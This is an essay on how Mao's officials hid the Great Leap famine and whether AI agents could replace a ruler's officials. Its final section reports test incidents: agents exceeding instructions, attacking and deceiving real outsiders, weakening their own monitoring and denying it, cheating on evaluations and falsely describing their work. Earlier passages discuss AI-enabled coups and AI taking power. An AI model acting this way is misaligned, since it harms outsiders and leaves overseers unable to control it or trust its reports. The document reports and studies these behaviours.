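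Villagers could not count on reaching Mao themselves, either. Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reviews a collection of archival documents that includes six cases in which local officials withheld letters to Mao or other leaders. A county secretary in Guizhou had the police stop a hundred letters. One, to Mao, described false harvest figures and mass starvation, and the writer ended up doing hard labour. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, some people walked to other counties to post their complaints.

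Mao's investigations were weak mainly because hosts prepared for visitors and cadres remembered what had happened to critics in 1957. The number of investigators mattered less. If six of his staff had each visited a new commune every fortnight, they would have covered 156 a year, or about 0.6 per cent of China's 26,000 communes. That would have been enough to discover a national famine, provided they chose the places themselves and nobody suffered for what the villagers said.

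Mao also received false evidence that seemed to explain the shortages. In February 1959 he circulated a report by Zhao Ziyang, then an official in Guangdong, about a county where meetings of cadres had uncovered large stocks of hidden grain. Some teams did hide grain, but cadres under pressure also confessed to hiding grain that did not exist. This made it look as though the big harvests reported earlier were real and the peasants were keeping the grain.

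On 25 March, at a conference in Shanghai, Mao called for relentless grain collection and said that peasants would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of the crop. A month later he wrote the letter telling the teams to be truthful. He wanted both honest figures and more grain, but officials who reported honestly could not always deliver more grain.

### The Lushan meeting

In the spring of 1959, officials could still argue for lower targets. Mao had asked Chen Yun to study the steel target, and Chen's *Selected Works* contain his letter to Mao about it, dated 15 May. Chen recommended 13 million tons for the year, well below the existing plan, and the leadership accepted this.

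The leaders met in July at Lushan, a mountain resort, expecting to correct more of the Leap's excesses. Peng Dehuai, the minister of defence and former commander in Korea, had toured parts of the countryside and doubted the grain figures. On 14 July he sent Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised exaggeration, waste and the belief that political enthusiasm could replace economic laws.

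Mao had Peng's letter printed and handed round. On 23 July he accepted some responsibility for the steel campaign but treated the criticism as an attack on the party's whole course. The meeting condemned Peng and three others as an "anti-party clique", and Peng lost his post as defence minister. Peng had sent Mao worse news from Korea and kept his command. Mao's secretaries had also criticised the Leap in private at Lushan, and Tian Jiaying escaped punishment only because Mao protected him.

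Every official could now see the danger of telling Mao that the Leap was failing. According to Bernstein, the party labelled 3.65 million cadres as rightists in the campaign that followed, and in 1961 it concluded that about 70 per cent of these labels had been wrong. The purge removed some of the people who might have reported honestly and frightened many of the rest. Cadres who had followed Mao's own instructions to back the moderate line that spring were especially at risk.

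The campaign arrived just before the autumn grain collection. Officials who had promised too much had to find the missing grain, so they accused villagers and junior cadres of hiding it. In Shizhu a commune secretary announced that any cadre who refused to join in beatings was a rightist, and 20 to 50 per cent of people died in parts of that commune. In Liling county, Hunan, cadres from 11 communes beat 120 people at party meetings and killed three.

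The state took 39.7 per cent of the 1959 crop, or 28 per cent after it returned some to villages that needed it. Historians' estimates of the deaths between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Most of the deaths were in the countryside, and the worst months came in early 1960, after villages had eaten what the collectors left them.

### Ambitious officials or an inflexible system

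Some provinces suffered far more than others. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui but 12.3 in Shaanxi. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attribute much of the variation to provincial leaders' careers. They compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had no vote.

Kung and Chen expected alternate members to try harder than full members to please Mao, because promotion to full membership brought much greater privilege and power, while few full members could hope to enter the Politburo. They estimated that the alternates' provinces had excess grain collection about 3 per cent higher and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. They calculated that political rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

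These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. The *American Political Science Review*'s *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors in its statistical models and indicators that make the core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the calculations. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared only leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in grain collection between these two groups was three times the average difference. This supports the original idea, but leaders near that line may not be typical.

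Meng and colleagues studied 19 provinces that had about 77 per cent of China's population. They calculate that the countryside kept enough grain from the 1959 harvest for 2,329 calories per person a day, nearly three times the 804 that they estimate people needed to stay alive. If so, millions starved because the grain was in the wrong places. Death rates were also higher in provinces that grew more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect.

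They attribute this to how the state set grain quotas. Officials fixed each area's quota before the harvest, using output figures that were often two years old because checking them took so long. The state took a larger share from fertile areas. When the harvest fell, the quota stayed the same. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain.

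| Tons of grain | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest, 20% lower | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest yields 336 tons, enough for all three places, but the fertile region goes hungry because it lost more grain than the planners had allowed for.

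To test this, Meng and colleagues predicted each province's harvest from its output two years earlier and its recent growth. They then measured how far the actual harvest fell short and compared the shortfall with deaths the following year, using data from 1954 to 1964. Larger shortfalls were followed by more deaths. They estimate that the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of famine mortality, depending on what else the model includes, and call this a rough calculation.

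The two studies disagree about how much local zeal mattered. Kung and Chen think that ambitious leaders took more grain than others. Meng and colleagues describe this explanation and their own as complementary, but they find that zeal added little once they accounted for farm productivity. They measured zeal by indicators such as steel growth, canteen membership and the scale of the 1957 purge, and found that the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. Their main tests did not include the leader's rank, so they did not directly refute Kung and Chen.

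The amount of food in the countryside is also uncertain. Meng and colleagues' calorie estimate is equivalent to about 237 kilograms of grain per person for the year, but in He and Wu's county figures, the average fell below 165 kilograms in the famine years. The studies cover different places and may treat returned grain differently. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the shortage was more widespread, and distribution between regions explains less of it.

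Rigid quotas and officials' fear probably made each other worse. A county that falsely reported a record harvest one year would have faced a higher target later, and after Lushan it was dangerous to ask for a lower one. Quicker harvest reports could have saved many lives in the system Meng and colleagues describe, but only if local officials had sent true figures and the leaders had acted on them. Peng's treatment made true figures unlikely, and the leaders' response to his warnings suggests that they were not ready to act on such figures.

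### How much Mao knew

Reports of hunger reached the party centre before the Leap was fully under way. On 25 April 1958 the Central Committee's General Office distributed a summary of telephone reports from 16 provinces and regions. According to the summary, 1.3 million people in Anhui had no food supplies, and 795 people had died in one county in Gansu. Nobody has shown that Mao read it, but his comments show that by April 1959 he knew about the deaths in Yunnan and the 25.2 million hungry people.

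The political scientist Thomas Bernstein argues in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned. By late 1958 Mao had recognised that officials were sacrificing villagers for production because they feared being called rightists. After Lushan he launched another, harsher campaign against rightists and promoted it into the spring of 1960. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (2010), Frank Dikötter, a historian who has used provincial party archives, calls the famine a direct result of forcing villagers into communes during the Leap.

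Some historians go further, citing Mao's remark at the Shanghai conference in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein thinks this was hyperbole, since Mao had shown real concern about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan the previous autumn and soon afterwards worried about the 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. The historian Anthony Garnaut argues that Mao was talking about industrial projects and meant that the state should drop half of them so that the rest would have enough materials. Garnaut's reading fits the subject of the meeting better, but subordinates who heard about the remark did not always take it that way. A poster that appeared in Shandong soon afterwards claimed that Mao had ordered half the population to starve.

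In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) objects to placing responsibility squarely on Mao and the central leadership. He used county data on deaths, harvests and weather in Sichuan, where conditions varied greatly under the same central policy. He accepts that the centre's zeal contributed significantly to the death toll but gives much more weight to how local cadres carried out its orders. Their conduct helps explain who died and where, but the campaign after Lushan better explains why so many cadres in different provinces behaved brutally in the same months.

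In early 1960, Mao probably did not know the scale of the deaths. In March he circulated a report from Guizhou that praised its village canteens, and told other provinces to copy them without exception. Guizhou's death rate that year was 52.3 per thousand, among the highest in China. He may have believed the report because he wanted canteens to succeed. Later that month he complained about abuses in Shandong and assumed that other provinces had them too, but he did not press hard enough to stop them.

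Bernstein's judgement therefore seems right for 1959, when Mao had plenty of evidence and chose to revive the Leap. By the following winter he knew less about current conditions, largely because he had punished people for describing them. Party editors chose which of the texts to publish, so the published ones could understate his knowledge.

### Investigation after Xinyang

In October 1960 a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, shocked Mao. Hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people there, about 14 per cent of the population. Yang Jisheng, a former Xinhua journalist, writes in *Tombstone* that officials in Xinyang had held back more than 12,000 letters. Mao blamed class enemies and lower-level officials and ordered investigations across the country.

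On his 67th birthday, 26 December, Mao told several bodyguards and secretaries to go to Xinyang instead of Shandong. He explained that Xinyang now had relief grain, so the trip would be better for their health. In *Speech At The Ninth Plenum Of The Eighth CPC Central Committee* (Mao 1961), he again spoke of the need for investigation and said that past leaders on both right and left had neglected it. In the same month as the speech, he also sent three teams under his secretaries to villages in Zhejiang, Hunan and Guangdong.

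After Mao asked for bad news, officials reported a great deal of it. About two-thirds of the 121 documents in the collection Bernstein reviewed date from 1961 and 1962. So many investigators set out that Mao soon read a report titled "A case of investigation becoming a disaster". Hu Yaobang, the head of the Communist Youth League, travelled through Hunan and Anhui for 25 days and wrote, "Unless one sees the situation with one's own eyes, it's impossible to believe".

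Liu Shaoqi spent more than a month in Hunan, and his *Selected Works* include his talk with peasants in his home village in May 1961. One of Mao's secretaries reported from Mao's own home district that villagers wanted to close the canteens, and within weeks the party let them do so. The state also cut its grain collections and began importing food.

The new openness ended at about the same time as the emergency. On 10 August 1962 Mao wrote a comment telling leading bodies to report to the centre and ask it for instructions more often. Two days later he attacked Deng Zihui, who ran the party's department for rural work. Deng had studied villages where families farmed their own plots under contract and had reported that the method worked. Mao abolished the department that autumn.

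## Arguments about whether AI would remove these limits

Stalin and Mao lacked the time to settle most matters themselves, and officials misled them about many of the others. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI agents might escape both problems. The strongest case for this has four premises: officials' own interests were the main obstacle to personal rule, AI agents would lack such interests, a system trained on the ruler's past decisions could settle new matters as he would, and he could check the results with little effort. Writers on AI have defended versions of these premises, though mostly when writing about companies or modern governments.

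Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the boldest case that AI would remove these limits in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw, and only the supply of computing power would limit its attention. Patel is 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

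A state could in principle work the same way, with copies of the ruler's judgement in every ministry and county. He would not make more decisions himself, because most matters would never reach him. The claim is that he could delegate almost everything and still get the outcomes he wanted.

### Agents without interests of their own

Economists call Stalin's difficulty with his ministers a principal-agent problem, which arises when one person acts for another but has his own aims. Patel writes that a firm staffed by copies would not have this problem. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about governments in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although the paper is a warning about AI. They write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build independent power bases, engage in corruption or challenge authority out of conviction.

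Even if a ruler could meet that condition, the Soviet record supports only part of the argument. The managers of the Cheliabinsk tank factory invented results to protect themselves, and agents with nothing to protect might have told the truth. But ministers' aims came largely from their posts. Kaganovich began demanding more rails as soon as he took charge of the railways. An AI agent running the railways would have the same reason to ask for more rails and a lower freight target if the ruler judged it by how much freight it carried.

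The ruler could instead judge every agent by the result for the whole country. A company can do something similar by measuring profit. Patel accepts, following the essayist Gwern Branwen, that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, and that a very large firm may drift from market demand. Stalin had no such measure for the Soviet Union as a whole. In 1933 he and Molotov agreed what the previous year's harvest "must be".

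Agents judged only by the ruler's approval have a reason to please him. Chatbots already show this tendency. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* says that training makes chatbots overly enthusiastic and that they often dismiss evidence against a user's delusions.

Officials' interests were only one of the obstacles. Stalin left plans unfinished because he wanted to be free to change them, and more obedient ministers would not have solved that problem.

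### Moving local knowledge to the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that advanced AI would weaken both parts of this objection. They think AI could turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and let headquarters process far more of that data.

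Their model has *N* local managers and a headquarters that can process the affairs of *K* of them. Let *λ* be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and *α* the share of that value the manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is then certain to produce more in total if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

Suppose 100 managers could each achieve half the value alone. If headquarters can process only ten of them, the model guarantees that centralising is better only when coordination multiplies the value of their effort by at least about 15. If headquarters can process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. Centralising may still be better below these thresholds, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

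Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and could then see each product's sales as they happened.

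These companies got their figures from customers' purchases, while Mao's harvest figures in 1958 came from officials whose careers depended on those figures. AI would help a ruler most where he could replace such reports with direct measurement. Satellite images could have shown the bare fields around Guangxi's record rice plot. Quick, accurate harvest estimates could also have let the state lower its grain quotas in time, if the leaders had been willing to.

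Other knowledge would be harder to centralise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI systems can fail in rare cases with little past data, and that people's more unusual preferences are hard to predict. They expect these gaps to shrink as AI improves. They add that nobody can write instructions for every situation, so agents on the spot may still need the right to decide.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move power away from the center. In a franchise, headquarters has much of the hard-to-copy knowledge, such as how to market and manage supplies. A restaurant owner with good AI might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of the firm.

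His argument assumes that many people can get the technology. A dictator could forbid that, though doing so would do some harm to the economy. If the dictator allowed it, his subordinates could also use AI against him, for instance to write false records for a factory and its accomplices that are consistent with each other.

### A system that imitates the ruler

To copy a ruler's judgement, engineers would collect the papers he had seen and what he did with each, then train a model to predict his response to new ones. The model would settle the cases where its predictions had high confidence and refer the rest to him. Engineers would then train it further on his answers.

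Stalin's and Mao's papers would be awkward material for training a model of their views. The files rarely show whether Stalin silently approved a draft or never looked at it. Counting silence as approval would train the model as if he had agreed with drafts he never read. A modern ruler could avoid this problem by recording every document he opened and every conversation he held, if he trusted the people or systems that kept the recordings.

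An AI would find it harder to learn which subjects the ruler wanted to decide himself. Even colleagues who had worked with Stalin for years misjudged this, as his 1933 rebuke over tractors showed. Some rulers find out how much they care about a question only when they see how someone else has decided it.

Rulers also change their minds when they hear an objection. Voznesensky talked Stalin out of most of the investment cut he wanted in 1947, whereas an AI that copied Stalin's first reaction would have made the cut in full. Su Yu persuaded Mao to put off crossing the Yangtze.

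In his essay, Patel expects firms to copy whole teams that work well together, which suggests that a ruler could copy his advisers as well as himself. He could then have a model of an adviser such as Voznesensky argue with his own model. But the adviser's model would need to learn from examples of frank disagreement, and frightened advisers rarely disagree openly.

Even a perfect AI copy of a ruler would repeat his mistakes. A faithful model of Stalin would have dismissed the June 1941 warnings of a German invasion, as he did. Human officials delay or quietly disobey some of a ruler's bad orders, while copies would carry them out everywhere at once.

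### How many matters would still reach him

AI agents could help the ruler read faster, but they would not give him more hours in the day, and they would probably create many more decisions for somebody to make. An agent that costs little to run can inspect every farm, draft a separate plan for every factory and propose changes daily. Each of these tasks produces choices that no ministry previously had the staff to consider.

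Wheatcroft's figures for 1934 are 3,945 Politburo items and 501 hours in Stalin's office. The table is based on the assumptions that subordinates referred 5 per cent of the items to Stalin and that he spent all his office hours on them. The number of items is then multiplied by a thousand. The 5 per cent and the thousandfold increase are invented.

| Matters a year | Share referred | Matters referred | Time for each |
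|---|---|---|---|
| 3,945 | 5% | 197 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,945,000 | 5% | 197,250 | 9 seconds |
| 3,945,000 | 0.005% | 197 | 2.5 hours |

The ruler can keep his two and a half hours for each referred matter only if his agents settle all but one matter in 20,000. He then personally decides the same number of matters as before, but his share of all matters is a thousandth of what it was. Working more hours or reading good summaries would help, but at the old referral rate, even ten times the hours would give him only 91 seconds for each referred matter.

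The agents must also pick the right 197. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in surveillance. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99 per cent accurate, it will catch most of the ten and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

The same arithmetic applies to the ruler's papers. Suppose he would want to see 200 of the 3,945,000 matters, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would send him about 39,600 matters, leaving 45 seconds for each. He could tell the filter to send only the 200 it ranked highest, but then he would not know which important matters it had ranked lower.

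The best reply is that a ruler can settle thousands of matters with one general instruction. With AI agents, such rules could restrict him less than the fixed ones Stalin resisted, because he could state a rule in ordinary language, add exceptions and change it the next day. The agents would not complain about the revisions as Soviet ministers did. But factories would still have to stop one job and start another when a rule changed, and the ruler would still depend on agents to tell him when a rule was producing results he had not foreseen.

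### Checking the results

Checking may be easier than deciding. Patel compares the central AI and its copies to a technique in which a small model makes quick predictions and a larger one verifies them. The ruler could also check a random sample himself. This would improve on the work of Mao's investigators, who often visited villages that had prepared for them.

If the ruler spent all 501 hours checking randomly chosen decisions, at ten minutes each, he could check about 3,000. If he found no mistakes, he could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one decision in a thousand was wrong. Out of 3,945,000 decisions, that could still leave nearly 4,000 mistakes, about as many as the items the Politburo recorded in 1934. Random checks are good at finding common faults, such as the false harvest reports of 1958, but poor at finding a rare, disastrous decision.

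The calculation also assumes that he can recognise a mistake in ten minutes. He could spot a false delivery figure that quickly if he had the warehouse's own records, but not a mistake in an investment plan whose results would take years to appear.

Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that if people review every doubtful case, alerts pile up and the state loses the speed that made AI attractive. Kulveit and colleagues think AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. A checker would help less if it were a copy of the system it was checking, because both could make the same mistake. A ruler with AI agents would need systems that differed from one another, as Stalin's overlapping agencies did, and he would have to settle their disputes.

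### Accurate news and the ruler's beliefs

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships, into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue the opposite in *Spirals of Delusion*, warning that AI can undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

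The political scientist Henry Farrell restated the reasoning in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He argues that officials manipulate figures that affect their careers, and that a system that learns from those figures will reproduce the errors. Democracies have similar trouble with biased data, but an authoritarian state has fewer open critics to correct it. Farrell describes the 2022 essay's arguments as "plausibility claims".

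He then reports a test by Eddie Yang, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. He found that self-censorship made the posts a poor guide to what people might say in a crisis. Adding more such posts barely improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, whose users were not writing under the same censorship, improved it significantly.

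Today's general AI systems are much more capable than the narrow tool for censors that Yang studied. They also learn from text written all over the world, so they already have some of the outside knowledge that helped his model. But his result depended on what people were afraid to write, and a better model cannot detect opinions that nobody has expressed, so a ruler would still have the least information about the people most afraid of him.

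Officials can misuse a digital system as well as feed it bad data. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that during a rural banking crisis in Henan in 2022, local officials turned the health codes on depositors' phones red to stop them from travelling to protest. Beijing had meant the codes to control covid. A ruler who replaced those officials with AI agents would remove this problem, so the objection applies most strongly to a state that adds AI to its existing bureaucracy.

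Replacing officials with AI would not make a ruler believe accurate reports. Stalin in June 1941 and Mao at Lushan both heard largely accurate news and rejected it. An AI agent need not fear prison, which might make it more honest than Golikov. But a ruler who disliked its reports could have engineers retrain it or choose a more agreeable system. If he did this repeatedly, he would be left with agents that confirmed his views, much as Mao was left with cautious officials after 1959. This could also happen faster than it did with officials, since one change would affect every copy of an agent.

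*Why did Putin invade Ukraine?* presents an economic model in which repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but raises what he would lose if he fell. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence in his subordinates, and makes more mistakes. AI might break this pattern by giving a ruler agents that are both loyal and very able. This is one of the better arguments for AI-assisted rule, but it works only if he can tell loyal disagreement from disloyalty. Mao failed to do that with Peng Dehuai, who had commanded his army in Korea.

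### Whether the ruler would still be in charge

Kulveit and colleagues raise a different objection that applies even to a ruler with honest agents and an open mind. They expect governments to give AI systems more and more of the work because rival states will do the same. Politicians might still formally make decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. People could fail to supervise the work closely because it would be too fast, large and complex for them to follow.

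A ruler could end up like the Politburo that Mao called a "voting machine", approving nearly everything his AI agents put before him because he lacks the time and knowledge to propose an alternative.

Patel's essay gives some support to this objection. In a footnote, he expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI managers, who would know almost everything, and outside shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing". The mega-Sundar at the top of his imagined company is itself an AI, so a human ruler would be more like the shareholders, unless he found some way to share in what his agents knew.

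A ruler could also lose power more suddenly. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 post by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about small groups that might use AI to seize power. One commenter replied that anyone who tried this would have to trust the AI, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with aims of its own would then have a good chance of taking power for itself.

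However, a ruler can delegate without losing power. After the war, Stalin let his deputies run most of the economy and still intervened when he chose. Ministers knew he could dismiss them, and other people were available to do their jobs. A ruler with AI agents would need a similar hold over them, such as the ability to shut a system down and govern without it for a time. That would be difficult once he had dismissed the officials who knew how the ministries worked.

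Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast, and no state has yet handed over its administration in this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such forecasts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A cautious ruler could also limit AI to tasks he could inspect. He would keep control of a smaller system but give up much of the capacity that made the idea attractive.

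### Holding power and governing well

A ruler who wants only to stay in office may not need to make good decisions about grain or investment. Mao kept power through a famine that killed tens of millions by most estimates, and Stalin kept it after the disastrous German invasion of June 1941. A reader commenting on Farrell's article argued similarly that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with reports from local officials and informants, and may not need especially accurate knowledge of what people think.

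AI could help a ruler more with holding power than with governing. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and that those people can refuse orders or let a government fall. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce that dependence. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also have less reason to keep its population educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without relying much on citizens' taxes.

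Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can give a regime this kind of security. They accept that it can identify people the police already know, but think it will remain bad at picking out unknown opponents from a whole population. Setting a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which anger innocent people, lets real opponents through. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code, yet millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using extreme violence, with help from foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

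The Iranian case shows that the cameras did not prevent an uprising, and that a government can misjudge its people badly and survive if enough armed men obey it. If machines provided that obedience, false alarms would be less dangerous to the ruler, because the people he had angered would have less chance of removing him. He would also have less reason to correct a policy that was ruining them.

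## How AI agents behave as subordinates

Companies that build AI agents use them for much of their own research, and the companies and outside testers have recorded how the agents behave. The results, nearly all from 2026, bear on three problems Stalin and Mao had with their officials, who passed too much work up to them, made false reports and staged displays for inspectors.

### How much work comes back

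OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's researchers use coding agents, which write and run software, has the best figures on completed work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

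The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working alone succeeded in 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a training run (the long computation that produces a model) for problems, but in 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents between March and October. The figures understate the improvement if researchers grew more confident and delegated harder tasks, but overstate it if they learned to delegate only suitable ones.

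In October agents still failed or needed help with 54 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, down from 77 per cent in March. This reduces a researcher's work only if the number of tasks stays about the same. A researcher who handed over 43 per cent more tasks in October than in March had as many unfinished ones to deal with as before. Use is growing. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September, though some of the increase may reflect more expensive models.

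The time needed to check agents' work limits how many one person can run. In an invented example, a researcher gives agents eight three-hour tasks. About four come back with problems, and each takes half an hour to understand and fix. The other four look finished, but the researcher spends ten minutes checking each. The 24 hours of work therefore take two hours and forty minutes of the researcher's attention. At that rate, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising could cover only 24 tasks. To run more agents, the researcher would have to check less, wait for better agents or let another agent do the checking.

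With millions of matters a year and Stalin's office hours, the ruler in the earlier example would have time for only one matter in 20,000, while OpenAI's researchers had to deal with more than half of theirs. For the ruler, the share that comes back would have to fall by a factor of about 10,000. Many government decisions are easier than AI research, and a completion rate that doubled in seven months could be much higher in another year, so the October figure doesn't show where the improvement will stop.

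People at OpenAI also still chose most of what to work on. In the terms used for Stalin, they started most matters and agents carried them out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents took on longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026, but that researchers rarely used them for high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on separate pieces.

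Nobody could read everything the agents write while they work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how Anthropic (2026) searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had entered outsiders' computer systems without permission. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who read each of those for one minute would need about 153,000 hours, or 51 years at the 3,000 hours a year assumed earlier for a ruler.

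The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it left out a set of transcripts that included the fourth. That incident happened in January 2026. Anthropic had a full record of what the agent did, but didn't find the incident until August, when it was collecting papers for an outside investigator.

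### Keeping to orders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026 while measuring how well models could break into practice networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most they could do. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

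eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company says Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. In the worst case it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for approval. No harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

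Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was deceiving were simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider, and then let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the target.

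After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often acted against their own stated judgement, though for some of them the gap between judgement and action depended on the wording of the question. A ruler who interviewed such an agent would hear a correct account of the rules but learn little about whether it would follow them.

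The model's arguments also favored one side. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason for deciding whether the target was real. Whenever a model used one, it was to argue that the target was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. Their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model.

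They then gave eight models 100 simulated security tasks, each beginning with a record of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
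| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to proceed, so it might have gone further against an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

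In the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July, the models likewise seemed to be pursuing their assigned tasks rather than aims of their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One stopped when it noticed that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. Models that pursue a task this way are more like the Chinese cadres who met a grain target by any means than the Soviet ministers who hid reserves. Unlike the cadres, who feared punishment, an agent has no career to lose, but in these tests pressure to complete an assignment was enough to make agents give false statements and break limits.

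Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that two agents doing routine tasks weakened the monitoring meant to catch bad behaviour, and that one of them denied having done it. With only two agents involved, the case shows that this can happen outside a test but not how often it does.

### False reports, flattery and refusal

An agent can also stay within its limits but misreport its work. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber abilities. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes testing models on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

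At first peralice thought even the 10 per cent was too high, because the model's accounts of its work made the automatic grader look mistaken. On closer inspection the accounts were false. The model had described solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the code did. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it shows how a plausible report can lead a supervisor to distrust an accurate checker. The managers of the Cheliabinsk tank factory had achieved much the same effect by reporting prompt and precise figures.

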